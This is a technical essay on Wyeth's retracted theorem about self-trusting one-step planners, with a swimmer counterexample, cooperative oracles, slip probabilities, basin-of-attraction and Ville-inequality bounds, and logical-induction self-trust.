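The swimmer stays on the shore because it doubts that it would swim. Giving an agent strong trust in itself from the start does not always solve this problem. In July 2025, Wyeth published a theorem that a one-step planner would do nearly as well as the best possible policy if it were nearly certain that it would keep following its own rule πS. He has since marked the theorem as broken. Its proof fails for actions the agent does not expect to take, and the swimmer is a counterexample.

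### When the self-model is exactly right

Suppose the agent knows the environment ψ, and its self-model gives exactly the same action probabilities as πS after every history, including histories that πS would never produce. In this case πS is optimal. The proof uses the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a history to the values one step later. For any policy π in the environment ψ,

V^π(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Q^π(h, a),

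Q^π(h, a) = Σ_e ψ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V^π(hae)].

The first equation averages over the actions the policy might take. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever follows. Both hold for any policy. An optimal policy also satisfies a stronger equation, V(h) = max_a Q(h, a), after every history, so no single change of action would improve it.

With an exact self-model, πS satisfies the stronger equation too, because the action-values it calculates are its true action-values and it picks the action with the highest value.

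If no single change to πS improves it, no combination of changes does either. Suppose a plan departs from πS a finite number of times. After its last departure it follows πS, so that departure is a single change and cannot have helped. We can undo it without loss, then do the same with the one before it, until only πS is left. If a plan keeps departing forever, the same argument shows that it gains nothing from its first n steps, and the rewards after those steps carry a total weight of only γ^n, which is about half a percent when γ = 0.9 and n = 50.

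Wyeth describes the same proof as expanding the value of πS into a chain of maxima, to any finite depth. He adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) implicitly relied on this reasoning when they used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI.

A swimmer with an exact self-model knows that it would swim after a jump, so it jumps. But the argument works only if the self-model is right after each departure from πS as well as along the path πS takes. If πS stayed on the shore and the agent knew only which histories πS produces, the agent would have no forecast for what follows a jump.

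### What Theorem 1 claims

Wyeth expected the result to survive a small amount of self-doubt. He assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights add up to 1, and that the true environment ψ is deterministic. Theorem 1 then claims that for every margin ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, if

ξ ≥ (1 − δ) · ψπS,

the value of πS at the start is within ε of the optimal value in ψ. A second part makes the same claim for all later times, under two further conditions. Discounting must be geometric, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, and only one action may be best under ξ at each step. The single best action, like the deterministic environment, stops later evidence from wearing the trust away. Geometric discounting keeps the number of steps that the proof has to look ahead the same at all times.

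Wyeth summarises the theorem as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." This would have been attractive because the agent only has to believe that it will probably go on choosing by the same rule, without assuming that it behaves well.

An almost exact self-model can still lead to a very different policy. If two actions look worth 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny change in the agent's beliefs can reverse their order, and πS then switches completely from one to the other. The proof therefore cannot assume that the policies almost match, and instead has two stages. The first is meant to show that each action πS takes is nearly as good as the best one available, and the second that a policy made up of such actions is nearly optimal.

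### The two lemmas

Let T_ε be the first step from which the remaining rewards have a total weight below ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, T_ε is 23. Let Q∗(a) be the value of taking action a first and then acting optimally in ψ.

Lemma 1 assumes that the agent keeps self-trust of degree 1−δ up to step T_ε, along histories that πS can produce. Its conclusion is that the agent does not badly underestimate any first action:

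Q_ξ(a) ≥ Q∗(a) − ε − T_ε · δ.

The proof splits ξ into the self-hypothesis and the remainder. Rewards are never negative, so the remainder contributes at least zero to the value of a. This gives Q_ξ(a) ≥ (1 − δ) · Q^πS(a), which is at least Q^πS(a) − δ. The proof then writes Q^πS(a) as the first reward plus the discounted value of following πS afterwards. It replaces that later value with the highest action-value at the second step, and does the same at each later step up to T_ε, losing at most δ each time. The result is a chain of maxima like the one in the exact case. Rewards after T_ε change the value by less than ε.

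Lemma 2 is the opposite bound, that the agent does not badly overestimate an action:

Q_ξ(a) ≤ Q∗(a) + ε + T_ε · δ.

The post prints minus signs here, but the rest of the proof needs plus signs. Wyeth only sketches the argument. If ξ forecasts percepts almost as ψ does, then no way of behaving can look much better than the optimal one really is.

To combine the lemmas, let a be the action πS takes and b the truly best action. By Lemma 2, Q∗(a) is not much lower than Q_ξ(a). Since πS chose a, Q_ξ(a) is at least Q_ξ(b). By Lemma 1, Q_ξ(b) is not much lower than Q∗(b). So a is nearly as good as b.

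The proof applies this comparison at every step up to T_{ε/2}. It sets δ small enough that the losses over these steps add up to at most ε/2, and the later steps add at most another ε/2. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, δ must be below about 0.000012 throughout the first 30 steps, which means more than 16 bits of trust. Wyeth warned that some of his constants might be off, but a wrong constant would only have changed how small δ had to be.

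### Where the proof fails

In a notice added later, Wyeth says the error is in Lemma 1. The agent's estimates for off-policy actions can be too low, and the expansion into maxima is then wrong. He thinks a cooperative oracle, a special kind of reflective oracle, might make a repair possible, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The expansion replaces the value of πS with the highest action-value at the next step. This is valid only if πS takes an action whose true value is close to the highest. But πS chooses by its own estimates, so if its estimate for a good action is far too low, it does not choose that action and earns much less than the maximum. The expansion assumes that such underestimates do not occur, which Lemma 1 was supposed to show.

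The first line of the proof mistakenly gives the self-hypothesis a weight of 1−δ and the remainder a weight of δ, their weights before the action. Q_ξ(a) is conditional on the action a, so the agent must first update those weights on a. If πS never takes a, the self-hypothesis assigns probability zero to a and loses all its weight. The estimate then comes entirely from the remainder, however small δ was.

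Lemma 2 is less affected, because the proof applies it to the action that πS takes. If πS is certain to take an action, seeing that action can only raise the weight of the self-hypothesis, so the estimate stays within δ of the true value. The proof applies Lemma 1, however, to the best action, which πS may never take.

Overestimates, unlike underestimates, also tend to correct themselves, because πS acts on them. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or open a door with nothing behind it, and the remainder predicts a reward of 1 for opening the door. If πS never opened the door, opening it would look worth 1, so πS would open it. If πS always opened it, the self-hypothesis would keep its weight and correctly predict a reward of 0, so πS would leave it shut. The oracle therefore makes πS open the door just often enough for the two options to look equally good. With δ = 0.001 and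 a remainder that opens the door half the time, πS opens it about once in 2,000 choices, and the agent loses almost no reward.

### The swimmer as a counterexample

We can turn the swimmer example into a counterexample to Theorem 1. The numbers and the calculation are ours, not Wyeth's. As before, staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The remainder assigns probability 0.5 to jumping and, after a jump, probability 0.9 to sinking.

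Suppose that πS stays. The self-hypothesis assigns probability zero to jumping, so after a jump only the remainder has weight. Jumping therefore looks worth 0.1, and πS stays, as we supposed. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of δ, so even an agent that gives the remainder a probability of one in a billion stays on the shore and falls 0.5 short of the optimum. For ε = 0.4, no δ above zero makes the theorem true.

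The example meets all the conditions. The environment is deterministic, since swimming always leads to the other island and sinking always leads to drowning, and staying looks better than any other action. If the agent ended up in the water, it would choose to swim, because swimming is worth more than sinking even under the remainder. The theorem restricts only the remainder's weight, so its predictions can be anything.

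Wyeth notes that his proof becomes simpler if we use Self-AIXI and tell it the true environment. That version would fail in the same way, because a self-model that gives πS a weight of 1−δ also has to drop πS after a jump that πS would not make.

Another possible fix is to stop the agent from learning about itself from the action it is considering, as in the causal version of Self-AIXI. The swimmer would then judge a jump with its old weights, value it at 1 − 0.9δ, and jump. But this protects the agent's trust through only one departure from πS, so the same problem can return one step later. Suppose that after jumping the agent can climb back out, which is worth 0.4, or set off for the other island, after which it must still choose whether to finish. If πS stays on the shore, an agent in the water has learned from its jump that it does not follow πS. It now predicts its behaviour from the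 remainder alone, expects to finish with probability 0.1, and climbs out. An agent on the shore that foresees this values jumping at about 0.4, so it stays.

### More than one consistent answer

Suppose now that πS jumps, instead of staying as we first assumed. The self-hypothesis then predicts the jump with certainty, so a jump strengthens the agent's trust. With δ = 0.05, the self-hypothesis has a weight of about 97% after a jump, and the agent estimates that jumping is worth about 0.98. So πS does jump, and this assumption is also consistent.

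Both answers come from the same δ and the same remainder. They differ because πS is defined circularly, and a circular definition can have several solutions (fixed points).

In a third solution, the agent randomises. With δ = 0.05, if πS jumps with a probability of about 0.021, a jump leaves just enough trust for jumping and staying to look equally good, so the oracle may randomise between them. A higher probability would make jumping look better, and a lower one would make staying look better.

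The agent cannot determine which solution holds by reasoning further, since each is self-consistent. The reflective oracle determines it, because each oracle has one particular set of consistent answers. The same program jumps with one oracle and stays with another, and the agent has self-trust of degree 0.95 in both cases.

### Cooperative oracles

This is probably why Wyeth suggested cooperative oracles. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, introduced them to choose among fixed points. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, so this game has a continuum of reflective oracles. A cooperative oracle picks the one under which both players cooperate.

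The general idea is to give every program a utility function and choose an oracle that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other oracle would make one program better off without making another worse off. Garrabrant counts only the programs on which a player depends, directly or through other programs. If every program counted, the condition would rule out no oracle, because for every program with some utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any change would make some program worse off. A third program whose utility is higher if the two prisoners defect is not counted, because neither prisoner consults the oracle about it. The choice is also limited to consistent oracles, which report accurately what each program does, and each program still follows its own code.

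In the swimmer's case, staying and jumping are both consistent, jumping earns twice as much, and no other agent is involved. A cooperative oracle should therefore select jumping, which would remove the counterexample.

That is far from a proof. Selection helps only if at least one of the fixed points is near-optimal, and nobody has shown that one always is for beliefs of the form in Theorem 1. The theory of cooperative oracles is also unfinished. Garrabrant describes as clunky his own test for whether one program depends on another, and he stopped his series of posts because a co-author was going to write up the work as a paper. A later post, *Distributed Cooperation*, describes a procedure that, like a cooperative oracle, finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game with any finite number of players. Somebody would still have to apply it to an agent that learns about itself over a long history.

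### Leaving room for slips

We can also remove the bad fixed point without choosing a special oracle, by having the self-hypothesis give each of the agent's choices a small chance, say 0.01, of coming out as the other action. An agent whose rule is to stay then gives itself a small chance of jumping by mistake, and after such a jump it still expects to swim with probability 0.99. The rest is the same as before.

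If πS stays, the remainder assigns probability 0.5 to a jump and the self-hypothesis assigns it 0.01. A jump is then 50 times as likely under the remainder, which makes it about 5.6 bits of evidence against the agent's trust in itself. With δ = 0.00001, the odds on the self-hypothesis fall from 99,999 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1. The agent therefore still trusts itself after the jump and values jumping at about 0.99. This contradicts the assumption that πS stays, so jumping is the only consistent choice.

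With δ = 0.05, the odds on the self-hypothesis start at only 19 to 1, and a jump reduces them to 0.38 to 1, a weight of about 28%. Jumping then looks worth about 0.35, so πS stays. Jumping is also consistent, since it looks worth about 0.97 if πS jumps. Staying is no longer consistent when δ is below about 0.024.

| Chance of a slip | δ | Value of jumping if πS stays | Value of jumping if πS jumps | Consistent without randomising |
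|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 | staying or jumping |
| none | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | staying or jumping |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.97 | staying or jumping |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | jumping only |

An agent's trust must therefore survive actions that it does not expect to take. Whether it does depends on how small δ is relative to the chance of a slip. Theorem 1 in effect sets that chance to zero, so no δ is small enough. The agent doesn't have to slip for its trust to survive, although its self-hypothesis is slightly wrong if it never does. It only has to think that it might jump and still be the kind of agent that follows πS.

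Suppose trust survives every departure from πS, so that the self-hypothesis keeps a weight of at least 1−δ after every history and next action, including those πS would not produce. Each estimated action-value is then within δ of the true action-value under πS, so the action πS picks is within 2δ of the best result possible from changing that action alone. Summing these losses with discounting gives a total shortfall of at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 when γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001.

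This assumption is much stronger than the one in Theorem 1, and slips secure it only if the agent starts with enough trust to absorb every departure. If the remainder gives a departure probability 1 and the self-hypothesis gives it 0.01, the departure lowers trust by 6.6 bits. Ten such departures in a row lower it by 66 bits, so a guarantee that covers all of them needs an initial δ far below one in 2^66. The swimmer's trust has to survive only one surprising action, the jump, so it is enough to start with a few more bits than the jump removes.

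### Results since then

Nobody appears to have repaired the theorem itself. A paper on reflective oracles that Wyeth and colleagues published a month later leaves aside how well Self-AIXI behaves off-policy. None of the titles of Wyeth's posts up to mid-August 2026 mentions a repair. In July 2026, *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduced an AIXI safety laboratory, still listed the question of how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

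The closest result is Kim and Lee's for Self-AIXI with random exploration, which requires no initial trust beyond a grain of truth. At each step their agent takes a random action with probability τ, so each of its |A| actions has a probability of at least τ/|A|. The slips are therefore real, and the agent's self-model includes them because the agent learns through merging to predict its actual behaviour.

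Like Catt and colleagues, Kim and Lee bound the shortfall at one step using the shortfall one step later, which may follow an action the agent would not choose. They need no off-policy condition, because their agent always has some chance of taking that action. Each further step can multiply the error in the agent's forecasts by |A|/τ, which is 400 with two actions and τ = 0.005. But the proof only needs to cover the steps before discounting makes the rest unimportant, and for any fixed number of steps, merging eventually makes the original error small enough that the multiplied error is also small.

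The shortfall is then at most 2τ/(1 − γ) in the limit, because the agent never stops taking random actions. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.005, this bound is 0.1. The proof does not establish how long this takes.

The guarantee also compares the agent with the best policy from the situation it has already reached. A swimmer that takes a random action in the water may drown, after which no policy could earn anything more, so its shortfall is zero. Theorem 1 was meant to cover the agent's value from the start, when drowning still counts as a loss.

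Exploration also has to be combined with the agent's own choices. Kim and Lee prove this for their main design, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, by letting it learn from the record of another policy. In a version of their example, a safe first move earns 0.3, while a risky one earns 1 if the player follows through and nothing otherwise. The other policy tries both moves but follows through only 15% of the time. Its record therefore contains many risky moves but doesn't show what AIQI would do after them. AIQI correctly learns from this record that the risky move has been worth 0.15 on average, so it chooses the safe one, even though it would have followed through itself.

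## The basin of attraction: how much evidence an agent can gather against its own policy

An agent that starts out trusting itself keeps updating on its own actions, some of which may count against that trust. Wyeth's theorem, which he has since marked as broken, needed the agent's trust to stay high for many steps. In the last part of his proof, he argues that it does. He calls the range of starting beliefs from which self-trust stays high its "basin of attraction". The error in the theorem does not affect this argument, which concerns only how the agent's beliefs change, not whether they lead it to act well.

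### A limited loss at each step

Let O_t be the odds on the self-hypothesis against the remainder after t steps. Each action and each percept multiplies these odds by its probability under the self-hypothesis, divided by its probability under the remainder. Since the probability under the remainder is at most 1, a step with probability p under the self-hypothesis provides at most log2(1/p) bits of evidence against that hypothesis, whatever the remainder contains. This limit is one bit when p is 1/2 and three bits when p is 1/8.

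Suppose that no step costs more than B bits. Each step then divides the odds by at most 2^B, so after T steps

O_T ≥ O_0 / 2^(BT).

To guarantee odds of at least K to 1 after T steps, the agent must start with odds of at least K · 2^(BT) to 1. If B is one bit per step, T is 20 and the target is 99 to 1, the starting odds must be at least 99 × 1,048,576 to 1, or about 104 million to 1. That is about 26.6 bits, of which 6.6 are for the target and 20 are for the possible losses.

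Wyeth needs this to work only up to a fixed horizon, because discounting makes later rewards unimportant. The horizon depends on the discount factor and on how close to optimal the agent should be, so he can fix it first and then choose the starting odds. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent needed more than 16 bits of trust throughout its first 30 steps. If each of those steps could remove one bit of trust, the agent would have to start with more than 46 bits, or odds of about 90 trillion to 1.

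If each step can halve the odds, the required starting odds double with every further step, so no finite starting odds are enough for all time. For his claim about all later times, Wyeth therefore had to find conditions under which a step does not lower the odds.

### A known world and a single best action

His conditions are that ψ is deterministic and that only one action is best at each step. The self-hypothesis then gives probability 1 to every action the agent takes and every percept it receives. Nothing that happens can count against it, so B is zero and the odds never fall.

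The odds on the self-hypothesis usually rise. If the rival hypotheses together give each of the agent's actions a probability of only 1/2, each step doubles the odds, and an agent that starts at 9 to 1 reaches 9,216 to 1 after ten steps. Some rivals may agree with πS everywhere on the agent's actual path. Their weight relative to the self-hypothesis never falls, so trust may level off short of certainty, but it cannot end up below where it began.

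Both conditions are demanding. An agent that is unsure which of two deterministic worlds it is in does not meet the first, because its ψ is a mixture under which the percept that tells the worlds apart has a probability below 1. The second condition concerns action-values under ξ, which change with every update, so a designer could not easily check it in advance.

### What a tie can cost

When two actions look equally good, the reflective oracle chooses between them at random. The chosen action therefore has a probability below 1 under the agent's own rule, and any rival hypothesis that gave it a higher probability gains weight relative to that rule. Wyeth puts the worst case at about |A| bits per step, where |A| is the number of actions.

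This figure comes from how the agent chooses among more than two actions. In the construction of Wyeth and colleagues, the agent compares actions in pairs, testing each new one against the best so far. Suppose four actions tie and the oracle decides each comparison by a fair coin flip. The first action is then chosen only if it wins three comparisons in a row, which has probability 1/8. Taking it can give the agent three bits of evidence against its own policy, one fewer than the number of actions.

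But when two values are equal, the oracle may answer with any probability, not just one half, and sometimes only a very lopsided one is consistent. In the earlier example, the agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or open a door with nothing behind it, and the remainder predicts a reward of 1 for opening. The two options look equally good only if opening the door leaves the agent at even odds between the self-hypothesis and the remainder. If the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of the self-hypothesis, opening the door therefore gives nearly ten bits of evidence against it, even though there are only two actions.

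Higher starting odds do not help. At a million to one, the oracle makes the agent open the door about once in two million choices, and opening it still brings the odds down to even, now a loss of 20 bits. Finding nothing behind the door then refutes the remainder and restores the agent's trust. But if the door led to a short corridor with the expected reward at the far end, the agent would doubt itself until it got there. This calculation is ours, and it reveals a gap in the basin argument, which assumes that we can fix B before choosing the starting odds. At a tie, the possible loss can grow with the odds, although the chance of suffering it remains small.

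When actions are tied, the agent's choices favour the self-hypothesis on average. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and a rival hypothesis predicts left with probability 3/4. A left turn provides about 0.58 bits of evidence for the rival, and a right turn provides one bit for the self-hypothesis. The self-hypothesis therefore gains an average of about 0.2 bits per choice, or about 20 bits over 100 choices. The word "attraction" fits in this sense, because an agent that follows πS tends to become surer that it does so whenever rival hypotheses predict something different.

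### Twenty identical choices

A particular run of choices can still go against the average. Suppose left and right tie 20 times in a row, the oracle answers evenly, and the agent happens to go left every time. This run has probability 2^−20 under πS, about one in a million, but probability 1 under the rule "always left".

The rival rule started with only part of the remainder's weight, so it gets less than the full 20 bits. In mixtures like Solomonoff's, a rule that takes K bits to write down has a weight of about 2^−K (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*). If "always left" takes 10 bits, the remainder gives the run a probability of at least about 2^−10. The run is then about 20 − 10 = 10 bits of evidence against the self-hypothesis, and an agent that started with odds of 9,900 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis ends at about 9.7 to 1.

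This difference has a name in the theory of algorithmic randomness, which studies what makes an individual sequence random. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) defines the randomness deficiency of a string x with respect to a distribution P as

d(x | P) = −log2 P(x) − KA(x),

where KA(x) is, up to rounding, −log2 of the probability that a universal mixture gives to x. A large deficiency means that x has a pattern which P does not explain. An irregular run of 20 lefts and rights also has a probability of 2^−20 under πS, but no short rule produces it, so the mixture gives it a very low probability too and its deficiency is close to zero.

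Few runs can have a large deficiency. The probabilities that the remainder assigns to all 1,048,576 possible runs add up to at most 1, so at most 1,024 runs can have a probability of 2^−10 or more. An agent choosing evenly therefore has at most one chance in 1,024 of producing a run with a deficiency of ten bits or more.

If the run of lefts continued, the loss would grow by about one bit per choice. *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) notes that adding n zeros to a sequence raises its deficiency by at most n plus a term of order log n. But the agent would almost certainly go right eventually and so rule out "always left". Hutter and Muchnik define an infinite sequence as random if the mixture's probability for its first n symbols never exceeds some fixed multiple of the true probability. A sequence drawn from the true distribution has this property with probability 1. Likewise,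 the agent's total evidence against πS would almost certainly stay finite, although no single limit would cover every run.

Wyeth notes this connection between algorithmic randomness and self-trust, which he had not expected, but does not develop it. In his setting ξ replaces the usual universal mixture, so he calls the quantity a "ξ-randomness deficiency", and results about ordinary mixtures may need new proofs for this version. Even for ordinary mixtures, a bounded deficiency does not guarantee that forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a random sequence on which the forecasts of at least one universal mixture never converge to them, even though the evidence against the truth stays bounded. Such sequences have probability zero.

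### When percepts are random too

When the world responds at random, percepts can also count as evidence against ψ. Suppose a job pays 1 or 0 with equal probability under ψ. A rival hypothesis in which the job always pays gains one bit on ψ from every payment. If the agent also faces a four-way tie that can lose ψ three bits, ψ can lose four bits in a single step, and 20 such steps would require starting odds of more than 10^26 to 1. The least likely percept determines the worst case, so ψ can lose 20 bits from a single sensor reading with a probability of one in a million.

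The agent may still follow πS under that rival hypothesis. The payments would then make it doubt ψ, its model of the world, but not its future choices. Wyeth's definition of self-trust does not distinguish between these two kinds of doubt, because the self-hypothesis combines ψ and πS, and evidence against either lowers the weight of the combined hypothesis.

Self-AIXI avoids the problem by updating its two beliefs separately, so percepts never change the weights in its self-model. Wyeth points out that he would not need to assume that ψ is deterministic if the agent were Self-AIXI and were given the true environment. Only the agent's own random choices could then be evidence against πS.

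### A guarantee without a horizon

The worst case assumes that every step goes against the agent. If the agent does follow πS in ψ, such runs are rare, and a classical result from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis limits how often they occur. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) explain it in terms of betting in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at odds given by a probability distribution P, never risking more than he has. If P is true, the probability that his money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes the case c = 2 as the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets, which is at most one half.

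The odds against the self-hypothesis behave like the gambler's money. When an agent chooses evenly between left and right, and the remainder is "always left", a left turn doubles these odds and a right turn reduces them to zero, so on average they stay the same. In general, let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the self-hypothesis and the remainder give to the next observation x. The observation multiplies the odds against the self-hypothesis by q(x)/p(x). If the self-hypothesis is true, the average of this factor is

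Σ_x p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ_x q(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover every x that the self-hypothesis considers possible. The odds against a true self-hypothesis therefore never rise on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this for posterior odds in a statistical setting, and gives Ville's inequality for any starting value Z_0:

P(Z_n ever reaches u) ≤ Z_0 / u.

Wyeth does not use this inequality, but it applies directly to his agent. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9,900 to 1 in favour of its self-hypothesis. For those odds to fall to 99 to 1, the odds against would have to rise from 1/9,900 to 1/99. The probability that this ever happens is at most 99/9,900, or 1 in 100.

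This bound holds over any number of steps, however strong the evidence from a single step. It covers ties, random percepts and the lopsided choice at the door. In that choice, starting odds of 999 to 1 fall to even with a probability of about 1/2,000, well below Ville's limit of 1/999. The table compares the starting odds an agent needs to stay at 99 to 1 or better.

| Evidence against the self-hypothesis | Length of time | Guarantee | Starting odds needed |
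|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Certain | 99 to 1 |
| At most one bit per step | 20 steps | Certain | 104 million to 1 |
| At most one bit per step | 30 steps | Certain | 106 billion to 1 |
| Any amount, if the self-hypothesis is true | Unlimited | At least 99% likely | 9,900 to 1 |
| Any amount, if the self-hypothesis is true | Unlimited | At least 99.9% likely | 99,000 to 1 |

The 1% in the fourth row includes agents whose trust dips only briefly. Shafer and colleagues warn that the highest value a gambler's money reaches exaggerates the evidence against P, because he may later lose what he won. Similarly, an agent that has just gone left seven times may have low trust only until its next right turn.

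The true chance of a dip is often lower than Ville's limit. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. Let b be the factor by which the odds against the self-hypothesis must grow and p the probability that they ever do. If the self-hypothesis allows everything that the remainder allows, then

1 = b · p + V + R.

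V is the average amount by which the odds overshoot the threshold, counting runs that never reach it as zero. R is the average value that remains on the runs that never reach it. Both are measured relative to the starting odds. For the agent choosing evenly against "always left", b is 100. Each choice either doubles the odds or reduces them to zero, so they first pass 100 at 128, after seven lefts in a row, which has a probability of 1/128, or 0.78%, instead of 1%. The terms are 100/128 for b · p, 28/128 for V and zero for R.

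The guarantee holds only if the percepts come from ψ itself. If ψ is a mixture that gives the true environment a weight of 1/1,000, an event can be up to a thousand times as likely in the true environment as under ψ. The limit of 1 in 100 then becomes useless, and the agent would need starting odds of 9.9 million to 1 to restore it.

### When something else controls the actions

Ville's inequality also assumes that the agent follows πS, but radiation that flips bits in a robot's circuits can make it act differently. If πS always takes a single action, the self-hypothesis gives every other action probability zero, so the first corrupted action refutes it, whether the agent started at 2 to 1 or 104 million to 1.

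From then on, the robot's beliefs about itself depend on the remainder, which may include a hypothesis that it follows πS except where radiation is high. Suppose the main alternative is that it always chooses at random between two moves. If the robot has made 20 correct moves in safe rooms, this record favours the first hypothesis by 20 bits, so the robot may soon trust itself again in safe rooms. But this can happen only if that hypothesis started with enough weight within the remainder, and a high starting trust in πS does not ensure that it did.

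The self-hypothesis cannot be completely refuted if it gives every action some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1/1,000, a single action can provide at most log2(1,000) bits of evidence against the hypothesis, which is just under ten. An agent that starts with odds of 9,900 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis still has odds of at least 9.9 to 1 after one corrupted action. Starting odds of 104 million to 1, which are enough for twenty surprises of one bit each, are also enough for two corrupted actions, after which the odds are still at least 104 to 1.

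Wyeth assumed such a floor for a different purpose. In one of his examples, interference gives every action some fixed chance of occurring, so that the agent's action-values become accurate. The floor caps the evidence only if the self-hypothesis also includes it. A robot that sometimes slips, but whose self-hypothesis rules out slips, would still lose all its trust the first time it slipped.

The floor puts the self-hypothesis at a slight disadvantage. With two actions, the self-hypothesis gives the expected action a probability of 0.999, so a rival hypothesis that gives it a probability of 1 gains about 0.0014 bits at every ordinary step, or one bit in roughly 690 steps. If the agent never slips, weight slowly moves from the self-hypothesis to the hypothesis that the agent follows πS exactly. This does little harm on the agent's normal path, because both hypotheses predict nearly the same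 actions there.

If the agent slips at exactly the rate it assumes, its self-hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality applies again. A slip may provide nearly ten bits of evidence against the hypothesis, but slips are rare enough that the probability of its odds ever falling a hundredfold is still at most 1 in 100.

### Why the agent should be able to lose its trust

A robot whose moves are out of its control should find this out. In the radioactive room of the earlier example, 70% of its moves are wrong. If the self-hypothesis gives a wrong move a probability of 1/1,000 and the remainder gives it 70%, each wrong move is 9.5 bits of evidence against the robot's trust in itself. If the odds start at 9,900 to 1 in favour of the self-hypothesis, two wrong moves in a row shift them to about 50 to 1 that the robot is unreliable in that room. If they start at 104 million to 1, three wrong moves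 in a row shift them to about 3 to 1 that it is unreliable there. The second starting odds are more than ten thousand times higher, but they delay the discovery by only one wrong move.

Wyeth sees two advantages in his approach: the agent's trust, unlike AIXI's, is not dogmatic, and experience can wash out the bias in the agent's prior.

High starting trust delays detection longer when the interference is slight. Suppose the robot slips in 2% of its moves, and the slip rate is 0.1% under its self-hypothesis and 2% under the remainder. Each move then provides, on average, about 0.06 bits of evidence against the self-hypothesis. An agent that starts at 9,900 to 1 takes about 220 moves to reach even odds, and one that starts at 104 million to 1 takes about 450. A designer who raises starting trust to protect against unlucky runs therefore also slows the detection of small faults.

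An agent may never detect some of its own faults. De la Peña and colleagues show that the term R in their identity also equals the probability, if the rival hypothesis were true, that the odds against the self-hypothesis would never reach the threshold. When the rival is "always left" and the self-hypothesis is an even choice, R is zero, so an agent that could only go left would certainly notice. When the rival makes the same predictions as πS in every situation the agent meets, the odds never change and R is 1. The agent would then keep its full trust in itself, however badly it might behave in situations that never arise.

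A designer can build almost any structure into the agent's beliefs, but when the agent updates, it treats that structure, in Wyeth's words, "like a weak suggestion". Experience can therefore easily undo the trust, and Wyeth is not sure whether it is good for an agent to have so few fixed beliefs.

### Trust along one path only

The basin argument is about the evidence the agent receives, and the swimmer that stays on the shore receives none against itself. Its world is deterministic and staying looks like the single best action, so if it starts at odds of 9,900 to 1, its odds never fall below that while it stays there. It is well inside the basin but still wrong about what it would do in the water.

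Judging a jump means updating on an action outside that path. As in the counterexample to Wyeth's theorem, this update can remove all the swimmer's trust, no matter how much the swimmer had on the shore.

A floor of 1/1,000 limits this supposed evidence to the same ten bits as real evidence, so a supposed jump could lower odds of 9,900 to 1 to no less than 9.9 to 1. But if the crossing required two actions that πS was not expected to take, the odds could fall to about 1 to 100 when the agent supposed both.

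## Securing trust by the decision rule or by logic instead of by prior weight, 2016 to 2025

The basin argument relies on a very high prior weight for the self-hypothesis, which Wyeth calls a "clumsy" way to secure trust. He would rather build in the agent's knowledge of itself through logical statements, perhaps using a method that Hutter and others devised for assigning probabilities to such statements, although no program can compute it. For the swimmer, a suitable statement would be that it chooses by its own rule in every situation it could reach, including the water. Prior weight on the self-hypothesis can't provide this knowledge, because the hypothesis loses that weight if the swimmer makes a jump that πS would not make.

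An agent that reasons only by proof has trouble trusting itself. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if this system proves X, then X is true" also proves X. A system that proved this for every X would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust*, this was a serious obstacle for early work on agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that probabilistic reasoning avoids this obstacle.

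### Trusting one's later beliefs

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them as it receives more proofs and runs for longer. It might give a probability of about 25% to the sentence "the trillionth prime number ends in 7" until it has computed the answer.

We can picture the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.25, anyone can buy or sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Ordinary Bayesian theory requires that no set of bets guarantees the reasoner a loss, a standard that a reasoner cannot be expected to meet before it has worked out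 all the consequences of its beliefs.

Their self-trust theorem concerns the price P_m(φ) that a sentence φ will have on some later day m. For any threshold p, the inductor's expectations on day n come to satisfy

E_n[φ · I] ≥ p · E_n[I], up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

Here φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. I is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range above p, and then stays at 1. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, given that it later assigns φ a probability above 95%, is at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

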